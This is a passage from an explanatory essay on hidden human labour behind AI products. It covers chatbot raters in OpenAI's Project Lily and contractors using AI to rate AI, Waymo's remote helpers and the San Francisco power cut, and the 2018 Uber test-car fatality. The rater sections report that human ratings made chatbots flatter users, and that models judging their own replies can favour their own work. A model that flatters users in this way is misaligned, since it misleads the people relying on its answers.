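If raters prefer A 73% of the time, the difference in score is 1, and if they prefer it 88%, the difference is 2. In the last stage, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

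Companies can now train models on mathematics and programming with less help from raters, because software can check whether a proof or a program works, but there is no such check for whether a reply is condescending.

### What Project Lily's raters saw and did

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI's Project Lily was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work, based on leaked documents and an interview with someone who worked on the prompts. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard and read what a user wrote, which may be a whole conversation. They summarise what they think the user wanted, then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT's replies.

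Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) says raters look for faults including emojis, "AI-speak", condescension and sycophancy. ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not to claim to know what an experience is like or introduce an opinion with "as a chef". Human ratings helped make chatbots flatter their users, and OpenAI is now using much the same method to reduce the flattery. The raters do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, so a pleasant, well-judged reply could score highly even if it was wrong. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often conflicted. The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, far more than most Mechanical Turk workers earned.

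The contractors did not see usernames, but above some prompts they saw a summary of the user's "memories", which could include what the person had previously used ChatGPT for and where in the world they might live. OpenAI told 404 Media that a program called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private.

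OpenAI had told users some of this, though not prominently. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, explains that the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI also says on a help page that a "limited number" of authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access users' content to improve its models, unless users opt out. An older copy of the help page has the same wording. A careful reader could have worked out that strangers might read her chats, but probably not that hundreds of people were doing so as a job.

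OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users that people might read their conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI pointed to a help page after the story came out. Google's Gemini, by comparison, displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who opt in. Two days after the report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

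Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, points out that no one hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training. He thinks the programme's scale and its use of real chats are new. The scale may be new, but in 2022 the InstructGPT contractors already worked largely with prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted.

### Raters who used AI

A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies had removed several contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. A single project could involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another, who admitted using AI, received a letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which hires many of the raters, said that its contracts prohibit language models and that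 it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. OpenAI declined to comment on the removals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

Some contractors are assigned to catch other contractors who use AI. Their instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation software. The instructions also forbid AI detectors, calling them unreliable. The checkers instead look for repeated words, frequent dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they are not allowed to tell a rater why she is suspected. This secrecy makes cheating harder to hide, but it also makes a false accusation hard to answer, such as when a rater naturally writes with a lot of dashes.

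Cox connects the problem to *model collapse*, in which models get worse after repeated training on AI-generated text. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that this can happen when each generation of a model learns indiscriminately from the output of the last, and that unusual cases disappear first. However, they studied text that models learn to imitate, whereas ratings are used to train a model to prefer some answers over others.

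Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and raters compare a frank reply with a flattering one. Raters who judge for themselves choose the frank reply 70% of the time. Others secretly paste both replies into a chatbot, which chooses the frank one only 40% of the time. By the formula above, the reward model will learn the following difference between the two replies' scores.

| Share of ratings that come from the chatbot | How often the frank reply wins | Frank reply's score minus flattering reply's |
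|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | +0.85 |
| One third | 60% | +0.41 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| All | 40% | −0.41 |

If the chatbot supplies a third of the ratings, the reward for frankness falls by about half. If it supplies more than two thirds, training would reward the flattery that OpenAI hired people to remove. These numbers are invented, but a chatbot could be a biased judge. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than people do. If a rater asks ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI may be paying for ratings that the model gave its own work.

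A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That is probably true of the random choices, which weaken the signal a little without biasing it. Raters who all consult the same chatbot are a bigger problem because they share its mistakes, like the workers in the earlier voting example.

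AI ratings are not always worse than human ratings. Anthropic has openly trained models on AI ratings since 2022, and in a 2023 study by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, people liked summaries from a model trained on AI ratings about as much as summaries from one trained on human ratings. But developers who choose AI ratings know which model supplied them and can compare a sample with people's judgements. If some of those people also use AI, the comparison is useless and developers can't tell which data to discard.

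It is hard to say how common this is. The 2023 estimate for Mechanical Turk, a third of workers or more, comes from a single summarising task. In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut AI use by about half, though the summaries then left out more of the important information. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed users of another crowd-work site, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. None of these figures covers professional raters, who earn more and have a steadier job to lose, and "tons" out of thousands could mean 1% or 20%.

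### Is AI disguised human labour?

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri documented the hidden workforce behind many online services. Casilli goes further in *Waiting for Robots*, arguing that much of what companies call automation moves work to badly paid people whom customers never see. Cox claims more modestly that the contractors on Project Lily are an important and overlooked reason chatbots improve.

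The usual reply is that people who trained a model are no more part of it than a teacher is part of a former pupil. A teacher helps cause a pupil's ability to do long division, but the pupil can later divide without the teacher, even if the teacher has died.

One can test both views by asking what would happen if the people stopped working.

| Product | The same evening | A year later |
|---|---|---|
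| Nate, before the bots | Almost no orders go through | The same |
| Just Walk Out | Doubtful receipts are late or wrong, and how many depends on whose account is right | Errors probably increase as shops and products change |
| ChatGPT | It replies as before | New versions have had less human guidance, particularly on tone |

Casilli's description fits Nate very well, if the allegations are true. The comparison with a teacher would be absurd in that case, since the contractors were doing the work themselves. The comparison works much better for ChatGPT, at least while someone is using it. A loom also depends on the past labour of the people who designed and built it, but nobody calls it disguised human labour. If past labour were enough, the phrase would apply to every machine and would not distinguish AI from the rest.

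Chatbots answer questions their raters never saw, including some the raters couldn't have answered. No rater could have written the 3-SAT algorithm or the later steps of the Riemann proof. A defender of the labour view could still say that raters supply the judgement the product sells, as a pianist supplies the playing on a record. The comparison has some merit when a chatbot reproduces a tone that raters have rewarded thousands of times, but a record plays only what the pianist played. The defender could also count everyone whose books and web pages the model learned from, but the same reasoning would make every educated person's work the disguised labour of others.

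The comparison with a teacher also has a weakness, shown in the right-hand column. Mr Jones's work was finished when the girl left school, while OpenAI keeps changing ChatGPT and hiring people to judge it. A year's subscription therefore pays partly for this continuing work, even though no rater has to act before a reply is sent. The raters are not part of the model that writes the replies, but they belong to the organisation that maintains the product. It would be reasonable to count them when asking what a chatbot costs to produce or who has read a user's conversations, but not when asking who wrote a particular reply.

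### Who is deceived, and what companies must disclose

Nate's investors have the simplest complaint, because they allegedly paid for technology that did not work. Its users got what they ordered, but they may have sent their card details and home addresses to a stranger when they thought only software would handle them. The criminal charges concern the investors. ChatGPT's users were talking to a real chatbot, but many did not realise that other people might read their conversations.

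Hidden workers usually know what they are doing, but concealment still wrongs them because customers who believe that software did the work have no reason to ask how the workers are paid or treated. The contractors who spoke to 404 Media needed anonymity because they were not permitted to talk to the press. Not all hidden workers are poor or unskilled. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist whose job reviewing AI-generated videos lets him afford to keep freelancing, and a graduate who spent months looking for media work before she became a trainer for the chatbot Grok. Raters who secretly use AI are also being deceptive, and this affects users who will never know about it.

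Disclosure laws mostly cover AI systems that pass as people. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but it has no equivalent rule for a person who passes as an AI system. California similarly restricts the use of undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes, but does not require disclosure when a supposed bot is a person. For cases like Nate, authorities have to rely on general laws against fraud and misleading advertising. Authorities can use these laws to punish a false claim of full automation, but the laws rarely require a company that has made no such claim to disclose that people do some of the work.

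Privacy law requires more when the workers see personal data. Under the EU's data protection rules, a company must tell people who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of recipient. Constantin cites a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, about an EU agency that had passed people's comments to a consultancy with the names replaced by codes. The court held that the agency should have told people about the consultancy when it collected their comments, whether or not the consultancy could identify anyone. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU bodies, but the wording is close to that of the general rules. By this reasoning, the absence of usernames doesn't excuse OpenAI from informing users. OpenAI might still argue that "trusted service providers" is a sufficient description, since the rule is about who receives the data and doesn't clearly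 require a company to say that a person will read it.

Users would learn more from a sentence beside the chat window, like Google's, than from a help page that few of them open. For work people do while a product is running, a number would be more useful than a general statement that people are sometimes involved, since Saniger could have made that statement too. Amazon could have settled much of the argument over Just Walk Out by publishing how many of every thousand receipts had waited for a person.

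## Robotaxis and their remote human helpers

Waymo robotaxis have no human driver, but their software can send questions to people in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. Unlike Nate, Waymo discloses that it uses these workers, but not how often they help. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports more than half a million trips a week, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a fleet of 4,488 cars.

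### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car's software sends a helper a question about which lane the cones close. The helper can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The helper can then answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. On one narrow, blocked street, a helper guided a car over a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, to let a truck past.

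According to Waymo's 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the software sends a request whenever a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if it could confidently proceed without help. An answer usually takes seconds. The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the situation before anyone replies. The helper then returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

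Waymo's software can reject a suggested path. In one of the company's videos, a car waits to follow a helper's path because a cyclist is about to cross it. This protection works when the car's own sensors can detect the danger, but less well when the software asks a question it can't answer itself, because it then has little to check the helper's reply against. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave it wrong information.

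If the connection fails, the car is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If the connection works but all the helpers are busy, a car that has sent a request to cross a junction may wait there. When nobody can solve the problem remotely, Waymo sends someone to fetch the car.

Helpers don't watch the cars between requests, so they can't do anything about a mistake that the software doesn't detect. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. If none of the cars sent a request, no helper had a reason to check on them. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips everywhere.

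### Remote advice and remote driving

*Remote driving* means steering, braking or accelerating a car in real time from somewhere else. Waymo's helpers give *remote advice*, which the software follows or rejects.

Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection than remote advice does. Waymo told Markey that a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a helper in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the helper is abroad. Someone driving from abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and their commands would take another quarter of a second to arrive. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers nearly seven metres in that half second, before counting the person's reaction time. That delay hardly matters to someone deciding which lane a row of cones closes.

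Markey asked seven companies the same questions in February 2026. The table combines their letters with the delay times they later reported to his staff.

| Company | Where the helpers are | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from an emergency tool | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
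| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from car to helper, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |

Tesla's helpers may take direct control only once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less and everything else has failed. Waymo's closest equivalent is an emergency tool that lets a specially trained helper prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off a fast road. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training. Some Chinese companies, including WeRide and Baidu's Apollo Go, rely more on remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

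Tesla argues that its approach lets a helper move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Otherwise, someone may have to move the car in person. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way. But a system that accepts steering commands from outside also gives hackers a target, which is one reason Aurora designed its trucks not to accept them.

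### How many helpers, and how often they help

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Roughly half of the helpers worked in the United States and half in the Philippines, where Waymo hires through other companies. Only the US staff handle collisions and other emergencies. The fleet has since grown by about half, so the February figures no longer give the current ratio of cars to helpers.

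Before helpers answer live requests, they study the software, watch experienced colleagues, practise on recordings of real events and pass a test for each kind of request. Waymo retests them every six months. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and learn the traffic rules where the cars drive. Markey's office objects that no other company in its survey has a substantial share of helpers without US licences. That worry is reasonable for questions that depend on American traffic law, such as when to stop for a school bus, but it matters less for questions such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

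Working conditions differ a good deal between companies. May Mobility gives its remote helpers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work, while Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests means little, because the software resolves most of them alone. That is a good reason to also publish the number of requests that a person answered. Based on the February figures, even if all 70 helpers had worked without a pause, they could have given 3,000 cars an average of only 1.4 minutes of help each per hour. Some of the cars would have been charging or parked, so the limit for a car on the road was somewhat higher.

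The most detailed public figures on remote assistance come from Cruise, a former competitor that belonged to General Motors. In October 2023, another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits. In November, after press reports about its reliance on remote staff, Cruise disclosed that its cars were in a remote assistance session 2% to 4% of the time, that a session began every four or five miles, and that it usually had one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

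By Cruise's figures, with cars requesting help 4% of the time and 20 cars per helper, requests would keep each helper busy for up to 80% of a shift. The real figure was probably lower, since Cruise also said that its cars resolved many sessions before a person looked. Still, a company could be close to running out of helpers even when its cars need no help 96% of the time and may sound almost independent.

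### When every car asks at once

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road, and each needs a helper for one minute once an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 helpers busy on average. If the company has 70 helpers on duty, only about one request in 200 would have to wait, according to the standard formula for staffing call centres.

If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and each car requests help four times an hour, the company needs 200 helpers. In the first minute, 200 requests arrive and its 70 helpers can answer 70, so the queue grows by 130 cars. It then grows more slowly, because waiting cars send no new requests. But if every car stands still until a helper answers, more than 1,800 of the 3,000 cars will be waiting after an hour, each for about 26 minutes.

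The 70 helpers were enough on an ordinary day because the cars ran into trouble for unrelated reasons, such as cones in one street and a badly parked van in another. A power cut gives all the cars the same problem at the same time. Better software might not help much, because if ordinary requests fell by half and the company cut its staff to 35, the same power cut would still require 200 helpers.

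On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its robotaxis in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to cross. Lights began failing around noon, and the cars handled them for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars remained stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

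Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it by hand. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. Its count of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis can't be right, since only 829 were in the area, and it probably counted stops as cars. According to the authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation.

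The invented company does much worse than Waymo did. Waymo (2025) said on its blog that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of them were not waiting in a queue. Ordinary traffic jams also caused some of the 1,593 stops. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, and at a city hearing in March it declined to give its ratio of helpers to cars. The evidence shows that a shortage of helpers held up some of the cars, but not how many.

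Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The cars waited in unclear situations, as Waymo had designed them to. Waiting is sensible for one car at one junction but works badly for hundreds of cars, especially when the remote helpers they need are already busy with others.

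Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a whole area as without power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". These measures are much cheaper than keeping 200 helpers on duty when 50 are enough on most days. But they address a problem Waymo now knows about, and an earthquake could confuse the cars in ways nobody has planned for and might also cut the mobile network.

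### Is the car autonomous?

Waymo says the car does the driving throughout. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the most widely used definitions of automated driving. At its Level 4, the system does all the driving under the conditions it was designed for, and brings the car to a safe state without relying on a person to take over. A helper who tells the car which lane is closed doesn't steer or brake. *Changing Lanes* compares the helpers to air traffic controllers, who aren't considered to be flying the planes.

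Imagining the cars without their helpers partly supports this view. The cars could still brake for a child who ran into the road, because helpers play no part in that. But they would get stuck more often, and a car stuck at a junction could endanger a patient by blocking an ambulance, even if its own passenger was safe.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that one could treat a Waymo as dropping to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which a person must supervise the car constantly, as a safety driver does in a test vehicle. The label doesn't fit very well, because Waymo's helpers see the scene only after a request and have no brake. Koopman is more convincing when he says that a person doesn't need to control everything to count as a driver. In the school bus case, for example, the helper's answer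 seems to have decided whether the car passed the bus.

On a broader version of this view, regulators should test and license the cars, the helpers and the network between them as one system. A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis in the power cut were blocking other robotaxis. A helper who deals with each car separately may not be able to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order. Testing a single car could not reveal this fault.

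Waymo's safety record covers its cars and their remote helpers together. The company told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. Helpers were available throughout, so the figure can't show how safe the cars would be without them. It is still good evidence of the safety of the service that passengers use. That matters most for licensing, and the case for testing the whole system doesn't depend on who counts as the driver.

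Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that training and procedures followed the industry's guidelines. Waymo announced the result in November 2025, a month before the power cut. An audit of procedures can't show what happens when requests surge. The law professor Matthew Wansley proposes that regulators also require simulated emergencies and audits that look for weaknesses, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026). He had called for such simulations before the power cut, in an October 2025 paper that Smart Cities Dive quotes.

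### Rules for remote staff

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings, so the rules depend on the state. California adopted the most detailed ones in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. They set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Texas is also introducing licences and requiring emergency plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

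The 30-second rule addresses one of the failures in San Francisco, where city officials said Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them. But the rule covers calls from emergency crews, so a company could meet it while hundreds of its cars were still waiting for remote help.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to licensing the whole service. If a car has nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator must be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The Act also distinguishes helpers from drivers. A car does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it, or its surroundings, in order to intervene immediately in the driving. That would cover someone watching a live feed with a finger on a stop button, but not a helper who only answers questions. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme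 into force in the second half of 2027.

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the government ban actual remote driving from abroad, partly because British authorities could do little about a driver in another country.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

Suppose a helper wrongly tells a car that the left lane is open, and the car injures a road worker. No US court appears to have decided such a case, so the general rules on accidents would apply. An employer is normally liable for harm its employees carelessly cause at work. If the helper works for a contractor in Manila, the robotaxi company might deny being the employer. The road worker could still argue that the company trained helpers or staffed the service carelessly, or that its software is defective because it accepts such advice. He would have little reason to sue the helper, who probably couldn't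 pay.

Under California's 2026 rules, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can send a notice to the company, even if the car was following a remote helper's advice.

In Britain, if the car was driving itself when it injured the road worker, he would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of an automated car pays for such injuries and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If someone was driving the car remotely, the road worker would probably have to prove under the ordinary law of negligence that this person failed to drive with reasonable care.

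If something went wrong, an investigator would have to work out whether the fault lay with the helper, the software or the company's staffing. Waymo says it logs every exchange between a car and a helper, so the log should show the software's request and how quickly the helper replied. The investigator would also need to read the company's instructions, because Waymo judges its helpers on speed as well as accuracy.

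## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: who is blamed when a person supervises a machine?

Waymo's remote helpers look at a street only when a car sends them a request. A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel while a company tests a self-driving car, has to watch the road constantly and catch mistakes that the software fails to detect. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Prosecutors later charged her and cleared Uber.

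### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver. The car was doing 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead.

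| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Would stay where it was |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Would stay where it was, then would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Would stay where it was, then would continue along the next lane |
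| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in the car's path, an emergency, but the software held off braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how objects of that type usually move. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it predicted her path as if it had just detected her. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane.

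The car's software never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test drivers routinely encountered such people and had trained with motorised dummies that moved into the road.

The software also had unusual rules for emergencies. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, it waited one second before doing anything. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard, or the driver could take over, but no sound alerted her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software was designed to slow the car gently rather than brake hard to make the impact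 less severe.

When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. A car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed at the strongest braking the police measured on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her if it had braked immediately, but at a much lower speed than the actual 39 mph.

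Volvo had fitted the SUV with collision warning and automatic emergency brakes. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its systems on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, in a British test centre's track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

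### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Her streaming account was playing a television programme throughout the trip, which Jones Day (2019), a law firm, identifies as *The Voice*. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

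She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet drivers used to record problems with the car. The tablet's records show no activity at the time. According to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020), she denied using her phone.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The widely shown video of the crash makes the road look darker than it was. When the police re-created the scene a few nights later, an officer in the same car could see a colleague at the edge of the road from 637 feet away.

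Nineteen minutes before the crash, an alert signaled that the software was about to hand back control, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later. In the emergency, the alert came a fifth of a second before the impact. Volvo's own warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, which might have given her enough time to brake, though perhaps not to stop.

### How Uber had arranged the job

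Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and removed the second person to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), competitors such as Cruise still used two people. Uber's driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to enter notes, and had nobody beside her to notice if she looked away for other reasons.

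Every car had a camera pointed at the driver, so Uber could have noticed. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

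Psychologists call her lapse *automation complacency*, a failure to monitor a machine closely enough to catch its mistakes, usually because it seldom makes them. It is closely related to automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's bad advice. The more reliable the machine, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure. A safety driver's job therefore gets harder as the car improves, until she has almost nothing to do yet must still be ready to act within a couple of seconds.

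The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber's testing division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. The NTSB also blamed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which it thought methamphetamine might have influenced. Signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, but the median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced the brick with rocks.

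### The charges

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so another county's prosecutor decided whether to charge the company. In a letter of 4 March, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". As Jones Day notes, the office did not explain why. It may have thought that Uber had taken reasonable care, or only that a case against a company would be hard to prove. It decided eight months before the NTSB adopted its report.

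The case against Vasquez went back to the local prosecutor, who charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She first pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Riess and Sottile report that the offence would count as a misdemeanour only if she completed the sentence. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), but no court examined the company's conduct.

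### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology in a similar way. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having only limited control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

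One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, while Elish draws attention to what came before it. The manufacturer knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Automation had also left two of the three pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and they then had to take control at a very difficult moment. The autopilot had met a certification standard that covered its software but not how well a crew could take over from it.

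Not every accident with an automated machine makes the operator a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered nothing. The operators could not detect the fault. Months of inquiry had traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time they became widely known. Elish concludes that people are more likely to blame the operator when an accident attracts attention immediately. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

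Elish thought it reasonable to question the job of safety driver itself, and the NTSB's later findings support her. But Vasquez fits the definition less well than the pilots do. They were working from misleading information as they tried to save the plane, while she had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and was required to put her phone away. Complacency explains why a supervisor's mind wanders, but it is a weaker excuse for Vasquez, who started a television programme before the car had left the garage.

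Vasquez deserved some blame because she was looking at her phone instead of the road, and a prosecutor had grounds to charge her. The concept would describe her very well if she had kept her phone in her bag and simply been daydreaming with her eyes on the road. She might have reacted just as late, and Uber's share in the death would have been the same.

Charging only her is harder to defend. A more careful driver would probably have saved Herzberg that night, but dismissing careless drivers one at a time, as Uber had already done with nine, would not have made the tests safe. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerts both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also let the software brake hard to soften a crash and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. These changes would help any driver, and Uber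 could have made at least the first at any time by reversing its own decision.

Finding Uber at fault would not have required excusing Vasquez, because blaming one party does not reduce the blame another deserves. If two people carelessly leave the same gate open, each is as much to blame as if they had done it alone. Vasquez was a crumple zone in the sense that she alone was punished for a death that investigators traced to many decisions.

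### Is there a responsibility gap?

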